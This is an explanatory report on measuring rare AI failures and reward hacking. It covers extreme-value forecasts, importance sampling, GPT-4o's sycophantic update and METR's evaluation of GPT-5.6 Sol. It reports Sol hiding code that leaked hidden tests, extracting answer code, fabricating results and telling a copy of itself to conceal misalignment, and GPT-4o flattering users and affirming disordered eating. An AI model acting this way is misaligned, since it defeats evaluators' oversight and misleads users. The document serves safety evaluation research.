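Both projects required knowing what to look for. CHERRL adds one bias at a time, as a fixed bonus for a visible feature, but a real judge may have many overlapping biases. The Evaluator Stress Test edits answers to find a judge's existing preferences, while in CHERRL the researchers know the shortcut before training begins. RHDA isn't given this information, but its tools include checks for familiar patterns. The planted shortcuts also all leave obvious traces in the text, whereas a policy that learned to make false claims more persuasively would leave fewer.

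SimHack needs software that can recognise the hack, and it can simulate only problems from the pool used in the reference runs. It also has trouble with hacks that the untrained policy almost never produces. If 1,024 samples contain no hack, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the simulator has to replace the zero with a small positive number. In the earlier example with Δ_h rising by 0.05 per step, changing the starting rate from 0.01% to 0.1% would move the onset from about step 184 to about step 138.

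The policies were also small by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters. More capable models may find loopholes in fewer attempts or invent hacks that the labelling software does not detect. Transfer from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is encouraging, but that is a narrow range to extrapolate from.

The threshold of half of all answers suits a developer who wants to know when a training run has stopped being useful, but it does not detect a policy that hacks 5% of the time throughout training. Such a policy never reaches onset, so SimHack's evaluation would record it the same way as one that never hacks, although it would produce 500 hacks in every 10,000 answers. Even the highest cheating rate that Hamin and Edelman found in real test records, 4.8%, is about a tenth of the threshold. Because the threshold applies to the average over all problems, a policy could also hack every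 answer to one problem in ten and stay far below it.

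## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer may test a model many times and see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a model fails with a small probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when np is about 3. A test with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. Lowering it to one failure in 10 million uses would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

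The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which many safety tests do not, because they record only one answer to each question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely token at every step, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

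An automated judge labelled these answers, and its rare mistakes add up over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the model always refused. The Olmo figure suggests that this judge wrongly flags answers less often than that, if it is equally accurate on every model.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts failures at deployment from a much smaller test. It starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour. Two queries may both get refusals in a test, but one with a probability of 1% is far more dangerous than one at 0.0001%.

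The forecast concerns how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. The researchers first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, the score is −1.93 for a probability of 0.1% and 0.37 for 50%. They then rely on extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the draws came from. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, this implies that for high scores

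log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The highest score to expect among n queries is the one that a share 1/n of queries exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The published version of this last formula has the wrong sign on b, although the line before it is correct.)

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor, where p is the query's elicitation probability. Suppose the factor is 2 and the worst of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million. The worst of 10,000 would have a probability of one in 1,000, and the worst of 100,000 about 3%.

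The researchers justify the Gumbel assumption partly by analogy with scaling laws, in which a model's loss falls predictably with more training. The analogy offers some support but does not establish the shape of the tail. If the scores had a heavier tail than the Gumbel assumption allows, as reward errors may, the forecast would be too low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a model without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers tested four versions of Claude from 2024. They mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling answers. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to predict the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

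The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

| Forecast | Extreme-value line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

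The line was clearly better, but an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The line's errors were better for safety, because it underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

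A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any sampled answer that contained a key term, which is closer to what a developer cares about. Forecasts for the worst query among up to 10,000 were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the worst query crossed 50% only at deployment, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases.

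The researchers also generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked multiple-choice questions about matters such as resisting shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The advantage was much smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no prompt in the test had exceeded 50%. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18.

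### Testing a forecast for fragility

Such a forecast can depend heavily on a single query. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest elicitation probabilities are 5%, 2%, 1.5%, 1.2%, 1%, 0.9%, 0.8%, 0.7%, 0.6% and 0.5%. A developer who sampled one answer to each of these ten queries would have an 87% chance of seeing no failures. At the same rates, such queries would cause about 1,400 failures in 10 million uses.

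The developer also wants to know how many queries will fail at least half the time, although the test contains no such queries. A least-squares line through the ten scores has a slope of −4.32 and predicts 14.5 of them in 10 million. The table shows how the forecast changes when the fit changes slightly, and includes a lower threshold for comparison. The changes in slope rotate the line around the centre of the ten points.

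| Illustrative fit | Slope | Queries that fail at least 10% of the time | Queries that fail at least 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten points | −4.32 | 2,610 | 14.5 |
| Largest point removed | −5.53 | 1,100 | 1.4 |
| Slope 20% flatter | −3.46 | 4,620 | 73 |
| Slope 20% steeper | −5.19 | 1,480 | 2.9 |

Removing the largest of the 1,000 queries cuts the 50% forecast tenfold if the other nine queries in the calculation keep their original ranks. If the developer ranks them again without it, the forecast falls to 0.03.

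A 20% change in the slope is modest, because ten observations determine such a slope only to within about 30%. The flatter slope adds about 58 failing queries to the forecast and the steeper one removes about 12, so the second difference, used earlier for banks, is about +23. If the two slopes were equally likely, the developer should expect 38 failing queries rather than 14.5.

The second difference is always positive because the forecast depends exponentially on the slope and so curves upwards, much as the debt ratio did. Its size is more useful, at 160% of the central forecast for the 50% threshold but only 17% for the 10% threshold, which is much closer to the data. A developer could report the forecast for the 10% threshold with some confidence but should give the one for the 50% threshold only as a wide range.

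The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest the same weakness. When they averaged forecasts from many random test sets, the error in the predicted share of queries above a threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore came from which queries the test happened to include.

### Searching for rare inputs

Other methods are designed to estimate tiny probabilities directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random input makes a model output a particular next token. They used three small transformers and eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.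 Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 model calls, so plain random sampling would almost always have found nothing.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, in which the rare event is more common. It then corrects for the change:

P(event) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x)] · 1(event occurs on x)

where p(x) is the original probability of input x, and the last factor is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under p and 10% under q, and q raises the probability of every triggering input equally. Each success then counts as 0.00001, and the average is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million.

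Wu and Hilton used two versions of importance sampling. The first samples input tokens more often the more they raise the target token's score on average. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that affect the score only in combination.

The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces the target token. The main version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 real activations yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

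The researchers graded each estimate q̂ of a true probability p by its Itakura–Saito loss, p/q̂ − log(p/q̂) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives average losses, and lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
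| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and the random walk was clearly ahead in the largest model. More samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, because they could not correct the error from its independence assumption. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is needed, because importance sampling fails when no one can find an input that triggers the event. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

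The experiments are far from practical safety testing. The event is always a single token, which a developer could filter out, and the input tokens are independent of each other, unlike those in real text.

### When the estimate is zero

The ranking in the table also depends on a correction that would be unavailable in practice, because it requires the true probabilities that the methods are meant to estimate. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula. They fitted the formula to known true probabilities and tested it on tokens left out of the fit.

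*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoided zeros but gave overestimates, which were largest for the rarest tokens.

They also tested a new method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten of the remaining activations passes each threshold, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the method discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest and alters the copies slightly.

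When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method beat recombination on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates counted much more than overestimates. A developer worried about missing a disaster might therefore prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate.

Splitting also depends on an assumed tail shape. The new method draws activations from a fitted distribution. In tuning, a normal distribution typically gave about five times the loss of a heavier-tailed one. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the worst underestimates to remaining errors in the fitted distribution. Refitting with different tail shapes would show how much an estimate depends on that choice, as changing the slope did in the earlier example.

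### Rare answers to a single query

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs, which yields the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening an internal direction associated with refusal, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. They can also mix the two models or switch back to the original partway through an answer, which keeps the weights from varying too much.

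With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers report that the method is 10 to 20 times more efficient overall. But the comparison leaves out requests with no harmful answer among the 10,000 samples, so it provides little evidence about probabilities below one in 10,000. For one request to the model Phi-4, the method estimated the probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion, which no practical number of ordinary samples could check.

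Importance sampling can also give stable estimates that miss half of the risk. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The unsafe version produces the first failure 10% of the time and the second only once in 10 million answers. A sample of 1,000 answers will almost always miss the second failure and give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true total. If the sample does include the second failure, that answer has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 1%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and proposes a method that makes the model less safe in repeated steps.

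*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of an unsafe version. It periodically moves sampling effort towards unfinished answers whose internal activations suggest that a failure is near. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety tasks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts related techniques from statistical physics. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments in that paper measured the readability of text from a model trained on children's stories, not harmful behaviour.

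### Failures outside the sample

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues all assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A new group of users can break this assumption just by phrasing requests differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording.

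They then used extreme-value theory to forecast the worst case among unseen rewordings, and the forecasts agreed well with the results. But they fitted the forecast to a test set of 30% of the rewordings and checked it against a deployment set of the other 70%, which was only 2.3 times as large. Since the split was random, versions of the same request probably appeared in both sets. This is a much easier task than forecasting for new users.

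Wu and Hilton suggest preparing for such shifts by estimating how often a model fails on a very broad distribution of inputs, which gives at least a small probability to anything users might send. The definition of failure would then have to be strict enough that a harmless model could not meet it by accident.

People who search for failures create a different problem, because they repeat and refine whatever works. In the invented test, the second-worst query had an elicitation probability of 2%, so someone who sent it 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting the bad output at least once. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not adapt, so their error figures do not cover people who adapt their queries.

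A test may contain no sign of a new type of failure. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, and the ten highest scores and every refit in the earlier table would then be the same as before. The developer would still forecast 14.5 queries that fail at least half the time, but 10 million uses would contain about 100 more. Jones and colleagues propose updating forecasts with queries from actual use, which would eventually bring the phrase into the data, though probably after it had caused failures.

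## GPT-4o's sycophantic update and GPT-5.6 Sol's disputed time horizon

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and discovered through actual use that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honest answers. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article that cites Bloomberg, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

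OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short account from just after the company withdrew the update, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a longer one from 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the first as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

### What OpenAI changed, and what it suspected

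OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

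Changes that are harmless separately can still do damage together. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

(1 − w) − 3w = 1 − 4w

When one change gives feedback a weight of 0.1, the honest answer scores 0.6 points higher than the flattering one. Three such changes together raise the weight to 0.3, and the flattering answer then scores 0.2 points higher. Training on that score makes flattery more likely, even though the honest answer would have scored higher in a test of any single change.

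OpenAI suspected something like this but did not establish it. In its first account, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an "early assessment" that the changes may have combined to cause the problem. It believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

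Testing this explanation would mean retraining the model with different combinations of the three changes, eight in all, and comparing the results. OpenAI reported no such comparison. It also published no measurements from successive stages of training, so outsiders cannot tell when the sycophancy began or whether stopping earlier would have helped. If the new mix of rewards favoured flattery from the start, the fault lay in the proxy objective rather than in how far OpenAI optimised it.

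### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on topics such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

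A small number of users then tried the new model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people, and seemed to like it. OpenAI judged these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If the model had learned to exploit people's liking for agreement, that would have looked like an improvement in the A/B test. The test was therefore very weak evidence that the model was honest with users, though it was good evidence that they liked it. Agreement among reward models means little for the same reason when they share a bias.

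A small trial can also miss rare harm. If one user in 100,000 received a seriously harmful reply each week, a week-long trial with 10,000 users would probably include no such case, while a release to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would produce about 5,000. Even if a case did occur in the trial, the trial might record it as a success, because a user who wants approval for a bad decision may well press thumbs-up.

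The only warning before release came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that the updated GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results from users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

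The testers were right this time, but how much weight to give them next time also depends on how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. OpenAI did not report this false-alarm rate, and it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to estimate the rate with any confidence.

### Withdrawal and new checks

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

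OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with deception, hallucination or personality block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models before release. In its first account, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction in training.

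Letting testers' concerns block a release addresses the failure most directly, because OpenAI overruled a warning. A sycophancy test should catch the same fault again but may miss a new one. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a quick thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy, since someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for months. Automated edits to answers would probably have added little, since the Evaluator Stress Test missed most answers that agreed with a mistaken user.

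### How METR measures a time horizon

OpenAI knew GPT-4o's scores but misread what they meant. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, independent testers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could not settle on a score. They were trying to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run.

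Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's procedure. Its 228 tasks mostly involve software, and an automatic scorer decides whether each attempt succeeds. Typically about four software engineers attempt a task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value. METR then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve:

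log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates from the runs. The chance is 50% when the right side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

### Three scores from the same runs

Sol cheated in more of its runs than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

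METR normally counts cheating runs as failures. It also calculated the horizon with those runs excluded and with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model, its inputs and its answers are the same in every row. Only the scoring rule changes, yet the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours does not account for the choice of rule because it assumes that cheating counts as failure, and the third estimate lies far outside it. Anyone who quotes a time horizon for Sol therefore needs to state the scoring rule too.

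An invented example shows why the rule can matter so much. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks without cheating. In 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly 45 times, fails honestly 35 times and cheats 20 times. The table gives the horizon calculated from a curve through the two success rates.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
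|---|---|---|
| Failures | 45% | 11 hours |
| Left out | 56% | 30 hours |
| Successes | 65% | 150 hours |

Raising the success rate on long tasks by 20 percentage points multiplies the horizon by 13, because the flatter curve reaches 50% far beyond the longest task in the test. METR's suite has the same problem. According to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take people an entire day, and METR considers 270 hours well beyond the range in which its suite is reliable. A horizon of 71 or 270 hours is therefore mostly extrapolated from the model's results on much shorter tasks.

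### What each rule assumes

Each rule makes a different assumption about how the model would have done if it could not cheat. Counting the 20 cheating runs as failures assumes that all of them would have failed, counting them as successes assumes that all would have succeeded, and leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded 56% of the time, like the runs without cheating.

That last assumption may be the least realistic, even though it sounds like a fair compromise. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, excluding the runs where it cheated leaves the easier ones and overstates its ability. It also removes data where the test has the least to spare, and METR found that this rule left none for several informative long tasks.

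The first rule gives the lowest estimate of honest ability and the third gives the highest, but even the lowest, 11.3 hours, could be too high. METR can reclassify only the cheating it detects, so a successful run with undetected cheating counts as a success under every rule. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. METR adds that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so these would need checking too.

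The right scoring rule also depends on what the evaluation is for. A manager who wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone worried about what a model could do to a poorly protected computer system might find the cheating more informative than the task, though a time horizon would be a strange way to report it.

### A lopsided interval

The interval for the middle estimate extends much further upwards than downwards. The estimate of 71 hours is about 5.5 times the lower end, but the upper end, 11,400 hours, is about 160 times the estimate. At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of one person's work. METR gave an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, where each end differs from the estimate by a factor of about 2.2.

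The invented example shows the same pattern. At a success rate of 65% on 16-hour tasks, the horizon is 150 hours. At 60% it is 50 hours, and at 70% it is 1,250. The average of those last two horizons is 650 hours, which is 500 hours above the horizon at 65%. Slightly overestimating the success rate is therefore likely to distort the horizon far more than underestimating it by the same amount. METR's upper limit shows that the remaining data hardly restrict the estimate from above, not that Sol can finish five-year projects.

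METR's three results show that the score is sensitive to the choice of rule, but not how much it would change under a fourth rule, such as giving partial credit. They do not give a second difference, because that requires evenly spaced points and the distance between rules is undefined.

### What METR concluded

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

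This is reasonable but weaker than a direct measurement, because a model can depart from the trend and other benchmarks may have loopholes too. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 88.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. That lead would disappear if cheating accounted for one in 100 of Sol's successes and none of GPT-5.5's. In its documentation for Sol, OpenAI acknowledged cases of cheating and of fabricated research results.

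OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had found and shared incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour, including one in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. The argument is limited because the misbehaviour people catch tends to be the easiest to catch. METR also notes that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may be better behaved or may have learned to evade detection.

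### Comparing models and trends

Transformer notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Counting Sol's cheating as success would appear to put it far ahead, but a fair comparison would have to treat cheating the same way for all three models.

The rate of progress might seem more reliable than the level, as with Taleb's inaccurate tape measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

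This reassurance holds only if the error affects old and new models in roughly the same proportion, and cheating may not. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, gives the earlier GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with exploits counted. If those unconfirmed figures are right, the gap between the two rules' horizons grew from about twofold for GPT-5.4 to at least 24-fold for Sol. Progress between the two models would then be about one doubling under the standard rule and more than four with exploits counted.

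The choice of tasks can matter as much as the scoring rule. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that 80%-success time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI. His OpenAI figure of 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment he made for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so it has no point for Sol. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations METR published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these evaluations include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate, but METR would still have to decide how to count cheating.

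In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful. Because people do the scoring, there is no hidden test suite for a model to extract. But if developers later train models on judgements like these, the models may learn to please the judges, as GPT-4o apparently learned to please its users.
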